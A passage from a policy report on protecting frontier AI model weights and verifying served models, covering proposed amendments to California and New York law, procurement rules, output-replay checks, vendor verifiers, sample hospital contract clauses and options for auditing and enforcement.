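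| Illinois' Act | Takes effect in 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Developers publish their practices; auditors assess internal controls | The legislature adds output checks, and auditors test them |
| EU Code of Practice | Enforcement due from August 2026 | Mitigations must meet a goal that covers insiders and non-state attackers | The security appendix lists output verification with a target |
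| US vetting framework | Voluntary | Mainly concerns what models can do | Testers record a hash, and developers replay outputs against it |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | In force | No specific rule | A new rule requires providers to keep records |

### Keeping a plan or meeting a standard

A legislature that wants output checks must decide who sets the level of protection. Under SB 53, the developer chooses what to promise, and the state punishes broken promises. A law could instead set a standard and punish any developer that falls short of it. The EU Code lies between the two because it sets a minimum goal but leaves the methods to the signatory.

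A clear advantage of letting developers write their own plans is that they can change their methods as the technology changes. John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point when technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. In output verification, for example, a developer that had promised to raise an alarm at every dangerous token could switch to the sequential test that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues published in October 2026. Under SB 53, it would only have to publish the change and explain it.

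But this approach gives developers a reason to make vague promises instead of precise ones. Suppose one developer promises to replay 12,460 responses a day and another promises "appropriate monitoring". If both developers' verification servers fail for a week, the first has broken its promise on seven days, and the penalty could reach $7 million if a court counted each day as a violation. The second has probably not broken its promise at all, and a third developer that never offered any checks has no promise to break.

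A set standard removes that incentive, because vague wording doesn't help a developer that misses the target. It also stops a careless company from saving money at the expense of a careful one. However, a regulator has to choose the numbers, and the published experiments used models far smaller than those at the frontier. A target set today might be one that nobody can meet, or might offer little protection.

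Developers hold most of the information that a regulator needs, such as how often honest replays differ on their equipment, and they have little reason to share it voluntarily. A duty to publish a plan could make some of it public, if the law specified what the plan had to contain. Singer and colleagues say that part of SB 53's purpose is to generate evidence for later policies.

The following amendment would add an eleventh subject to the list in SB 53.

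> (11) Detecting unauthorized transfer of model weights through model outputs. The framework must state:
>
> (A) whether the developer verifies a sample of outputs and, if not, why not;
>
> (B) the method it uses and how many outputs it checks each day;
>
> (C) how much of the weights an intruder could copy through outputs before the developer had a 95% chance of detecting the theft, and what tests support this estimate.
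>
> The developer may redact its answers to (B) and (C) from the published framework, but must send them to the Office of Emergency Services. A developer that checks fewer outputs than it stated under (B) does not violate its framework if it records the failure and corrects it within seven days.
>
> "Unreleased model weights" means weights that the developer has not made available to the public.

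The seven-day allowance protects a developer that makes a precise promise and then has an ordinary breakdown. Without it, developers would probably give vague answers under the amendment. Redaction is reasonable because publishing an estimate that a thief could take everything would help thieves identify a weak target. The public would still learn whether the developer verifies outputs, and customers and journalists could ask about it.

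The legislature would also need to protect the redacted answers from public-records requests. SB 53 already exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use, but that exemption doesn't mention frameworks.

A set standard would fit New York's RAISE Act better, because the state has an office that can issue regulations and update the numbers. This draft would add a new section to the act.

> (1) This section applies to a large frontier developer if the outputs of one of its unpublished models, across all providers, total more than one-tenth the size of the model's weights in twelve months. (2) If a leak through outputs is fast enough to copy all the weights within a year, the developer must maintain checks that have at least a 95% chance of detecting it before it has copied 1% of them. (3) The office may change these numbers by regulation and must review them every two years. It must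 not require a particular method, but must publish at least one that it presumes sufficient. (4) Any company that serves the model for the developer must give the developer the records needed for the checks. (5) For the first year, the developer must report its results to the office but faces no penalty for missing the target. After that, the attorney general may recover the penalties in section 1427 for each violation.

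The last sentence is needed because section 1427 of the RAISE Act lists the failures that lead to a penalty. The list currently covers missing or misleading documents, unreported incidents and a developer's failure to follow its own framework, but not failure to meet a new technical target. Paragraph (4) is needed because the Act, like California's, doesn't otherwise cover a cloud host that only serves someone else's model.

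Suppose the illustrative service, which sends out 1,000 GB a day from a 1 TB model, has no output checks. It could still comply with the California amendment by saying so, giving its reasons and sending the state its estimate, which in the worst case would be that the entire model could leak in a single day. Under the New York amendment, it would be breaking the law once the trial year ended.

A developer that sent out only 50 million tokens a day from a model of the same size would fall below New York's volume threshold of about 68 million, but in California it would still have to explain whether it verified outputs. That seems right, since an explanation costs little compared with a verification server.

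Both amendments would keep the $500 million revenue threshold. Revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, but that matters less here because a company that sends out enough text to hide a model's weights in will usually have paying customers.

### Federal override and pending bills

Any state amendment could face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can't repeal a state law by itself, and after it was signed New York amended its Act and Illinois passed a new AI law. But Congress could override state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

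The New York amendment would be the more likely target, because it would require developers to run equipment and meet a numerical limit, while the California amendment would mostly require them to explain what they do. Different limits in each state would also make little practical sense. If New York required developers to detect a theft before 1% of the weights were taken and Illinois required it before 0.5%, a developer would have to meet the Illinois limit everywhere, because responses sent to customers in either state could carry pieces of the same model's weights. Requirements for written plans cause less trouble, since a developer can write one plan that satisfies several states.

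This is a good argument for putting a leakage target in federal law. The target could go in the "Great American AI Act", a bipartisan discussion draft from two members of Congress. Under the draft, the federal government would license independent verification organisations, and large developers would have to hire them for audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). Congress could include the leakage target in what these organisations test. A state version is also possible, since Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

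Congress could also adopt something like SB 53 as the national standard and prevent states from going further. Developers would then have to keep their security promises nationwide, but none would have to promise an output check. To avoid that, a federal bill could include the leakage target or let states keep stricter rules on weight security.

Even if Congress never passes an AI law, a developer's contract with a federal agency could also release it from some of its state obligations, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the contract's terms.

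## Writing the requirement into contracts and procurement

A buyer can require output checks by contract before any legislature acts. Private contracts work better against model substitution than against weight theft, because they bind only the companies that sign them. A hospital can recover money from a provider that served the wrong model, but a bank attacked with a stolen model has no contract with the developer. A government buyer can also use its contracts to protect the public.

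### What US government buyers require

The strongest US procurement provision on weights is section 1513 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026. The section, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to make contractors follow it. The framework covers model weights and must address tampering and theft. Its strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, must offer protection similar to that of national security systems. Unlike California's SB 53, the section also applies to companies that only store or host a model.

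Section 1513 doesn't mention checking outputs. The Pentagon could add replays, but contractors may wait years for any rules. The section sets no deadline for the framework, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The Pentagon must build the framework on existing programmes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which assesses contractors' security. CMMC began with the fiscal 2020 act and became final only in autumn 2025. The Pentagon has since halted CMMC's next phase, according to Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps*. In September 2026 officials were still reading contractors' suggestions for reform, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*.

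Section 1533 of the same act may offer a quicker route. By June 2027 a Pentagon team must complete a framework for assessing AI models, with testing procedures and security requirements, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The team could require contractors to show that the model they serve is the one the Pentagon tested.

A bipartisan Senate bill would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to disclose who can access their model weights and to report a theft within 72 hours of discovering it (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). That deadline gives companies no reason to look for theft, because the 72 hours start only when they find one. A duty to check model outputs would require them to look.

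Civilian agencies have a different clause, which the General Services Administration (GSA) put into effect on 19 October 2026. It mainly protects the government's data. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), it applies when an agency buys a language-model product that handles such data, and it overrides any conflicting terms the seller posts online. The clause covers weights in only one respect. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) explains that when the contract ends, the contractor must delete weights fine-tuned for the government.

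The GSA clause comes closer to output verification than the defence rules. Agencies can run automated benchmarks on the system their staff use, so a contractor can't rely on a demonstration version. The contractor must also supply a summary of its "model routing decisions", which could show which model answered a request, but Zava notes that this requirement applies only if the system records them.

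Benchmarks are a poor way to detect a compressed model. If compression lowered a model's score from 85% to 84%, an agency would need about 20,000 independent questions per version to have an 80% chance of noticing. A replay can detect 4-bit compression from a few paragraphs of output. The contractor must report a change that materially degrades performance within seven days of identifying it, but a contractor that never measures the effect of compression may have nothing to report.

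An agency may already be able to go further and assess a model's identity. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the government's right to assess a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", which could include model identity. So far, officials have paid more attention to the content of model outputs. The Pentagon's October 2026 procurement guidance concerns "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

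Agencies already rely on FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services. Under the June draft of the GSA clause, a contractor that kept its FedRAMP approval would have met the requirement to keep government data separate from other customers' data, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. That separation doesn't stop someone from stealing the model, so an agency that wants the weights protected should ask for that separately, for example by citing NIST's control on exfiltration, SC-7(10), and setting a leakage target.

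### Developers and their cloud hosts

Developers and cloud hosts negotiate most of their security terms privately, so outsiders know little beyond what the companies announce or a government imposes. Developers have good reason to negotiate hard, because compensation may not cover their losses. Suppose a host earns $20 million a year from serving a model, and the contract limits its liability to one year's fees. If the model cost $78 million to train, as RAND reported for GPT-4, the host's maximum payment after a theft would cover about a quarter of the training cost, and none of it would go to people the thief later harmed.

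The developer should therefore negotiate for control and evidence. The contract could require the host to keep its administrators off the verification server and let the developer choose which responses to replay.

A dishonest host could log the correct responses while sending customers different ones. The developer can test for this by opening ordinary customer accounts and comparing the answers it receives with the host's logs. As with random replays, about 460 comparisons would almost certainly expose a host that changed 1% of responses. Like a chip licence, the contract also needs rules on storage and access to stop the host from copying the weights directly.

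### Moonshot's vendor verifier

The developer of an open-weight model has less leverage over hosts, because they can download the model without signing a hosting agreement. Moonshot AI responded by testing the hosts of its Kimi models and publishing the results.

Its first verifier examined tool calls, the structured requests a model makes when it wants to run a search or use another program. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that the software sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the answers with those from Moonshot's own service. One measure is whether the tool calls follow the required format. The other is whether the host's model decides to call a tool on the same prompts:

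$$F_1 = \frac{2B}{M+H}$$

Here $M$ is the number of prompts on which Moonshot's service called a tool, $H$ is the number on which the host's did, and $B$ is the number on which both did. If Moonshot's service called a tool on 50 prompts, the host's on 45, and both on 40, the score would be 80/95, or 84%.

The two measures can give different results. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports that, in the November 2025 results for Kimi K2 Thinking, the host Fireworks made 1,703 tool calls, all in the correct format. That was 13% fewer than the 1,958 made by Moonshot's service. The same table gives Moonshot's own Turbo service a similarity of only "73% or more". The tests used a temperature of 1, so some disagreement is normal, and 73% isn't evidence that a quarter of the answers were wrong.

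Moonshot later released a broader version with six checks. One uses long mathematics problems to expose compression and memory bugs that short tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports widespread differences between Moonshot's own service and other hosts, but attributes a significant share of the complaints the company received to incorrect sampling settings.

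An honest host can also fail because of the developer's mistake. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to match Moonshot's scores using vLLM. The article advises users to download newer copies of two Kimi models because Moonshot had corrected the files that format conversations. A host that had installed the earlier files exactly as published could have failed.

Moonshot names no penalty for hosts that fail its Kimi verifier. It plans a public leaderboard and gives hosts early access to test models, so a host with poor results mainly risks its reputation. Moonshot also competes with the hosts it ranks, because it sells access to its own models. A customer can make the verifier binding by writing a minimum score into its contract with the host, but the customer should have an independent party run the test.

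### A design with automatic fines

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that ties money to verification by requiring each operator to put down a deposit before it can run models for customers. All the listed authors work for Eigen Labs, which sells the service.

The operator runs the model with software that gives the same output every time on the same type of processor. The operator publishes an encrypted copy of the request and response, along with a signed receipt. For a limited period, anyone can challenge the result. If someone does, a committee reruns the request inside trusted execution environments and compares the two outputs byte by byte. If the committee votes against the operator, the operator forfeits some of its deposit, and the challenger and committee members receive shares of the forfeited amount.

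Alves and colleagues calculate when cheating stops being worthwhile. If an operator gains $G$ by cheating, stands to lose $S$, and has a probability $\pi$ of being caught, it expects to lose money when

$$(1-\pi)G-\pi S<0, \quad\text{or}\quad \pi>\frac{G}{G+S}.$$

If an operator saves $50,000 a month by compressing a model and risks losing a $1 million deposit, the chance of being caught would need to be just under 5% a month to deter it.

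In the experiments, 10,000 runs on Nvidia H100 processors gave identical results, and the reproducible software added about 1.8% to response times. No outputs matched between H100s and older A100s. Faulty memory could also change an output when error correction was off, so an honest operator with a bad memory chip could automatically lose money.

The voting rule could also let a minority of the committee punish an honest operator. The operator forfeits money unless at least two-thirds of the committee finds that its output matches, so slightly more than a third of the members could force a forfeit and share the proceeds. A safer rule would require two-thirds of the committee to find a mismatch before anyone paid.

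EigenAI suits open-weight models best, because the committee members need the weights to rerun a request. A hospital should be cautious about publishing patient records in a shared store, even if they are encrypted. The paper says the operator never sees the unencrypted text, but this is hard to reconcile with its description of the operator running the model and encrypting the request afterwards.

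### What consumer law adds

A dated model name, such as Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, identifies the version a customer is buying but not its numerical precision. If the provider misstates the precision, consumer law may help even when the contract is vague. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, but customers can't sue under the FTC Act. California's Unfair Competition Law allows private claimants to seek the return of money they paid, but not damages for other losses.

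A customer with a good contract only has to show that the provider failed to deliver what it promised, not that an advertisement was misleading. The contract can also settle in advance what counts as proof and how much the provider owes.

Notice of model changes is just as important. According to Zava, Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire the model named above on 30 November, giving customers 61 days to test a replacement. The GSA clause calls for contractors to make reasonable efforts to offer access to a new major version for at least 30 days before replacing the old one. A private buyer can copy that term but may lack the government's bargaining power.

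### Sample clauses for a hospital

Suppose a hospital pays $25,000 a month for access to Qwen3-30B-A3B, the open-weight model from the replay experiments, to summarise patient records. Because the weights are public, an independent checker can replay the responses, and the hospital can choose the seeds without risking a leak of secret weights. Having the hospital choose the seeds prevents the provider from searching afterwards for one that makes a false response look genuine.

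The numbers in this draft are illustrative.

> (1) Model. The provider must serve Qwen3-30B-A3B using the published weights identified by hash in Schedule A, with 16-bit weights and working memory. Schedule A also lists the processor, software, conversation format and sampling method.
>
> (2) Seeds and records. The hospital must send a random seed with each request and keep the prompt and response for 90 days. For the same period, the provider must keep the seed, settings, software version and name of the company that ran the model, but not the patient's text.
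>
> (3) Random checks. Each week, the hospital must randomly select 100 responses it has already received. An independent checker must replay 300 tokens from each, combining shorter responses where necessary.
>
> (4) Tolerance. Before the service starts, the checker must run the set-up in Schedule A on its own machines and replay 3,000 samples. It must flag any later sample with more mismatches than the highest number found in any of these. The provider fails the week if the checker flags four or more samples.
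>
> (5) Confidentiality. The checker must work on the hospital's systems, follow the same patient-privacy rules as the provider, and report only scores.
>
> (6) Notice. The provider must give 30 days' notice of any change to Schedule A and 60 days' notice before retiring the model. It may install an urgent security fix immediately if it tells the hospital within 24 hours.
>
> (7) Remedies. After a failed week, the provider has ten days to identify a set-up that uses the agreed weights and precision and reproduces the flagged responses within tolerance. If it succeeds, it owes 5% of that month's fee for any change it failed to report. If it doesn't, it must refund all fees since the last week it passed and pay for the checks, and the hospital may end the contract.
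>
> (8) Subcontractors. Any company that runs the model for the provider must accept clauses (1) to (6) in writing. The provider is responsible for that company's failures.
>
> (9) Precedence. These clauses override the provider's online terms.

With 3,000 honest samples, the checker can be 95% confident that it will flag at most one honest sample in 1,000. At that rate, an honest provider would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of failing at least one week in a year.

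The refund in (7) is modest because US courts may refuse to enforce an agreed sum that punishes a company instead of reasonably estimating the customer's loss. Clause (8) matters if the hospital buys through a medical software company. Zava explains that under the GSA clause, if an outside provider controls when a model is retired, the contractor mainly has to pass on the notice within five business days. The hospital needs firmer commitments than that from whoever runs the model.

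### Testing the clauses on a compressed model

The table applies the clauses to match rates that Karvonen and colleagues measured. It assumes that honest samples average no more than three mismatches in 300 tokens and that the checker flags a sample with 12 or more. It also treats mismatches as independent, though real ones may not be.

| What the provider serves | Average mismatches in 300 tokens | Samples flagged |
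|---|---|---|
| Agreed model and set-up | 3 or fewer | Under 0.1% |
| Agreed model on an older processor | 9 | About 20% |
| Agreed model with compressed working memory | 12 | About 54% |
| Agreed model with different software | 15 | About 82% |
| Model with 4-bit weights | 21–24 | About 99% |

If the provider quietly serves the 4-bit version to everyone, the checker will flag almost all 100 samples in the first full week. If the provider uses it for only 10% of requests, the checker will flag about ten, and the chance of a failed week is still about 99%. The provider can't avoid detection by recognising test questions, because the hospital picks its samples from real requests after receiving the answers.

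A provider that compressed only 1% of responses would have about a 2% chance of failing each week, or roughly 70% over a year. But it would have little financial reason to do so. If compressing every response saved $5,000 a month, compressing 1% would save about $600 a year, while the refund for a single failed week would be about $5,800.

A provider using the older processor or the different software would also fail the check almost every week, even though it was serving the agreed model, so (7) allows an explanation before a refund. The checker can rent the older processor and repeat the replay. If the responses now match, the provider has only failed to report a change. A provider that had used the 4-bit version would struggle to find any full-precision set-up that reproduced its answers.

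The clauses need to change if the hospital buys a closed model. If a cloud host serves the model, the developer can replay the hospital's sample and report the scores. If the hospital buys directly from the developer, the developer would be checking its own responses, so the hospital would need an auditor with access to the developer's systems.

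## Who audits and who enforces

A hospital can hire its own checker and stop paying a provider that fails, but the people a thief might harm with a stolen model can't. They depend on somebody else to inspect the developer and punish it if its checks don't work. No US body yet has both the legal power and the technical skill to do this for frontier models.

### What a security regime needs

Mitch and colleagues found the same four elements in all the US security regimes they compared for RAND:

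- leadership with enough authority, staff and expertise to run the regime
- security requirements that companies must meet
- verification, such as audits, inspections or compulsory reports
- enforcement, through fines, lost privileges or bad publicity

When one of these four was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more common. A leakage target is only a requirement, so a law that sets a target still has to supply the other three.

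The study's case histories are more useful than its ratings. The researchers couldn't say which kind of regime works best because too little is public about how secure the regulated companies are. They also interviewed few current employees of AI laboratories.

### Health care, payment cards and electricity

HIPAA, the US law that protects patients' health records, covers more than a million health care providers, insurers and related organisations. In its early years the government mostly relied on them to assess themselves. When officials began auditing a sample, they found widespread violations, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Pentagon also relied on contractors to vouch for their own cybersecurity. In 2019 its auditors found that some didn't even use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

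HIPAA's enforcers also had too few staff. The number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to 60 at one point, while breaches and complaints rose. That left about one investigator for every 17,000 organisations, so inspecting them all would have taken more than 300 years if each investigator had inspected one a week.

Frontier AI is easier to supervise because it has so few developers. A regulator with sixty investigators could assign ten to each of the six companies that signed the White House accord. But a duty to serve customers the advertised model would also cover the many companies that host open-weight models. Statistical tests of those models' responses could help the regulator decide which hosts to audit, much as incident reports help the Nuclear Regulatory Commission choose which sites to inspect.

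Outside audits can fail too. The payment-card industry requires merchants to scan their networks for weaknesses, but researchers found that some scanning tools didn't consistently detect known flaws, so merchants with serious security problems received certificates. An auditor with a poor leak test could likewise certify an insecure AI developer, so someone needs to test the auditors as well.

The electricity industry shows what legal authority adds. After a 1965 blackout cut power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, the industry set up a council to write voluntary reliability standards. Some companies didn't follow the standards, and the council couldn't force them to. It asked Congress for help, and in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history, Congress made the standards enforceable. The industry still writes them, but a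 federal commission approves and enforces them.

This arrangement uses the industry's expertise without relying on voluntary compliance, though the standards may end up weaker than a regulator would like. A government review in 2019 found that the grid's cybersecurity standards didn't fully cover the practices recommended by a leading standards body. For AI, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, could draft a method for output checks, and a federal agency could enforce it. Enforcement should ideally begin sooner than it did for the grid, where it took 40 years and two blackouts.

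Legal authority can also lapse. Federal rules for high-risk chemical plants set 18 security goals and let each plant decide how to meet them, much as a leakage target would. But the government didn't update its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade, and nobody has been able to enforce the rules since the law behind them expired in 2023.

### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues propose four ways to govern AI security. They leave the detailed controls open, so any of the four could include output checks. They rate the options as follows.

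| Option | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with collaboration | Low | Low | Low |

These are judgements, and they aren't entirely consistent. The researchers call industry certification a light burden in the study's summary but a moderate one in their detailed comparison.

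Government-enforced standards would need an act of Congress to turn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates models, into a regulator. Its inspectors could visit developers, interview staff and compare what they saw with the developer's security plan. They could test the verification server on site and examine signed records of past checks without taking a copy of the weights. Specialists from the NSA or from CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, would also try to break in. Employees could report violations confidentially, which would be especially useful for catching a provider that switched off a check between inspections.

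A developer that failed an inspection would first get a deadline to fix the problem, such as 30 days for a critical failure. If it missed the deadline, the regulator could fine it. For the worst violations, the study suggests a fine of $10 million plus, for instance, $5 million a day, capped at perhaps 2% of annual revenue. A company with $20 billion in revenue would reach its $400 million cap after 78 days. The greater threat to a company that size is probably the regulator's power to stop it from training or deploying frontier models until it fixed the problem.

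The study's example thresholds would need to change. They would require yearly audits of developers whose models took between $10^{23}$ and $10^{26}$ operations to train. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B falls in that range, at about $7 \times 10^{23}$ by the usual estimate, but anyone can download its weights, so auditing how well Meta guards them would be a waste of time.

Authorization for federal use could begin sooner, because the White House can change procurement rules without Congress. A developer seeking federal business would choose an assessor accredited for AI by FedRAMP, the federal cloud-approval programme. The assessor would test the developer's output checks and review its security plan, and the authorization would last perhaps two years. If the developer fell short and didn't fix the problem, the government could bar it from new federal work or revoke its authorization.

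How much a developer feared this would depend on how much it sold to the government. The audit might also miss the copy of the weights that a thief would try to steal. Mitch and colleagues note that developers can already offer models to agencies through approved clouds without applying the full set of controls to their own development environments. FedRAMP has also had capacity problems, and delays have led some agencies to use services it hadn't approved.

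Under industry certification, a consortium of developers would write the standards, accredit auditors and publish a list of certified models. An auditor would test the output checks with whatever access the consortium's rules allowed, and a committee would decide whether the developer had passed. Some committee members might work for competitors, so the committee should see the scores but not the details of how the developer runs its model. The consortium could withdraw a certificate and publish the reasons. Losing a certificate might worry a company with many customers, but it would hardly affect one that kept its best model for internal use.

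Self-regulation with collaboration has no compulsory checks. The government could share intelligence, help vet staff and lend developers its penetration testers, who look for weaknesses in a system by attacking it. Those testers could examine the output checks if the developer invited them, but the developer would face no penalty for ignoring what they found.

Mitch and colleagues say the choice among the four options should depend mainly on how dangerous policymakers think the models are and whether market incentives are enough. For models that could cause severe harm if stolen, government enforcement is the only one that covers developers who don't volunteer. For output checks meant to protect consumers, certification might be enough if customers could still sue, because a mislabelled open model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

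### The White House accord

Current US policy is closest to self-regulation, with outside auditors added. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page accord calls for four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent auditor or evaluator assesses it, and a board committee oversees the results.

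The accord had no dates until 3 December, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company has now agreed to do.

| What each company has agreed to | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
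| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Set minimum company standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Have independent board members meet to check compliance (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

The accord sets no date by which an auditor must finish. A company could hire one on 31 December, agree on a two-year project and still meet every deadline. Semafor, which broke the story, called the accord "nonbinding" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026) adds that companies face no clear penalty for missing a deadline, and that the White House says only that they "will aim" to meet the commitments.

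The accord doesn't appear to cover weight security or output verification. Neither the long quotations in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) nor Mascellino's summary mentions them. The accord calls for companies to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that the models don't hack other systems. A developer could do all of that and still guard its own weights badly. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls work, so it would examine replays only if the company had chosen to run them.

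The accord also leaves out two important hosts. Amazon and Microsoft run closed models for other developers on their clouds, but neither signed.

The January standards are the best opportunity to widen the scope. The companies will write the standards themselves and have agreed to meet regularly to develop best practices. They could commit to protecting weights and replaying a sample of public responses. According to Mascellino, the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, so the January standards could become the starting point for a statute.

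The administration has shown little interest in going further for now. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice-president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. That complexity is a fair objection to some kinds of audit, but a weaker one to auditing output checks, because an inspector can test those checks with planted responses without understanding how the model works.

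Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force has adopted a charter, and Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that it has told laboratories to report incidents. Its leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to Ruberry (2026) in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The FTC's presence could matter because the agency might have a deception case if a developer falsely announced that it had hired an independent auditor, even though the accord itself has no penalties. It would be much harder to prove that a company had failed to "aim" for something.

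### Which body could enforce a rule

The table compares the main candidates. The entries are rough judgements.

| Body | Legal power | Technical skill | Security clearance | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Strong | Moderate; can bring in experts | No US clearance | High |
| California's attorney general | Can sue over broken promises | Low without outside experts | Not routine | High |
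| CAISI | None over developers | High for testing models | Available to federal staff | Moderate, because developers volunteer |
| Defence and intelligence agencies | Mostly through contracts | High for attack and defence | Yes | Mixed, because they also use the models |
| Private auditors | Only what a contract or law gives them | Varies widely | Some staff may have it | Low if the developer chooses and pays them |

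The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal position. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, that is up to $600 million. But most leading developers keep their weights and senior engineers in the United States, so the office will often depend on documents and remote tests, and a remote test can't show that a verification server is isolated.

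California's attorney general has lawyers and can issue subpoenas, but has no standing team to inspect a verification server. The Hugging Face case suggests that subpoenas don't always produce useful records. With signed daily results, the state's lawyers could show a judge the date a promised check had stopped without explaining how replays work.

CAISI has worked with developers on evaluations and writes security guidance, but it can't compel anyone to take part. It also has to stay on good terms with developers, since one that disliked its findings could stop cooperating. Congress could solve this by giving CAISI the right to inspect. Until then, its best role is probably to publish approved methods for output checks and to test the firms that want to audit those checks.

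Defence and intelligence agencies know the most about the attackers that weight security is meant to stop. NSA and CISA already offer free penetration testing to defence contractors, but the agencies' authority over AI developers is limited. A June 2026 order created a way for national security agencies to see the most cyber-capable models early, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that developers take part voluntarily and the government can't block a launch.

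These agencies also have mixed motives. They want to use the models themselves, so they may hesitate to suspend a supplier. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in widely used software may prefer to keep it secret and exploit it abroad, even though it could let a thief reach an American developer's weights. The agencies are better suited to attacking a developer's defences and reporting the results than to deciding on penalties.

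No candidate does well in every column, so it makes sense to divide the work. CAISI could approve the methods, private auditors could do the routine testing, government specialists could attempt break-ins, and an attorney general or the Commission could bring enforcement cases. This resembles the electricity sector, where the people who write the technical rules don't have the final say on enforcing them. Each body might assume another is watching, so one of them should be required to publish each year which developers the auditors examined and which they didn't.

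### When companies pay their own auditors

The accord leaves each company to choose its auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't specify who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right about the gap. Some of the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained in 2023 also called for third-party oversight without specifying who would do the auditing, as O'Brien and Miller reported at the time.

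An auditor can please a client without lying, by examining only the systems that work well or by accepting the developer's explanation for a bad result. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's controls and then assesses them. In output verification, that firm might choose the alarm threshold and later certify it as reasonable.

The small number of frontier developers makes this worse. If three audit firms split the six companies that signed the accord equally, each would have two clients, and losing one would cost it half its business from those companies. An auditor in that position will hesitate to report a serious failure.

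Output checks have an advantage over most of what auditors examine, such as a company's "security culture". Another inspector can repeat the test and compare the numbers, which makes it much easier to prove that an auditor was too generous. If an auditor reports that a verification server flagged 95% of the altered responses planted in its input, a regulator could plant another 100 of the same kind. A server that really catches 95% would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing 15 or more, so that many misses would give the regulator good reason to question the auditor, the developer or both.

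A law could also change who chooses and pays. This is one possible clause, with illustrative numbers.

The regulator must choose the auditor at random from a list of approved firms and set the fee. The developer must pay the fee to the regulator, which pays the auditor. The developer may reject one firm but must give written reasons. No firm may audit the same developer for more than four years in a row. The auditor must not have designed, sold or operated any control it examines, and it must disclose its dealings with the developer and the developer's competitors. It must test the output checks with altered responses that the developer can't tell from ordinary ones, and the regulator must repeat part of the test. The auditor must send the same full report to the regulator and the developer on the same day, and must list the systems it did not examine.

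Developers will object most to (1), because a firm they didn't choose may also work for a competitor. The right to reject one firm deals with the worst cases, and (2) reveals the conflict. A regulator might approve weak firms, but the repeated tests in (3) would tend to expose them.

The six companies will probably have chosen their auditors before any legislature could pass such a clause. They could still follow (2) and (4) voluntarily. At a minimum, each should publish its auditor's name, what the auditor will examine and when the audit will finish.

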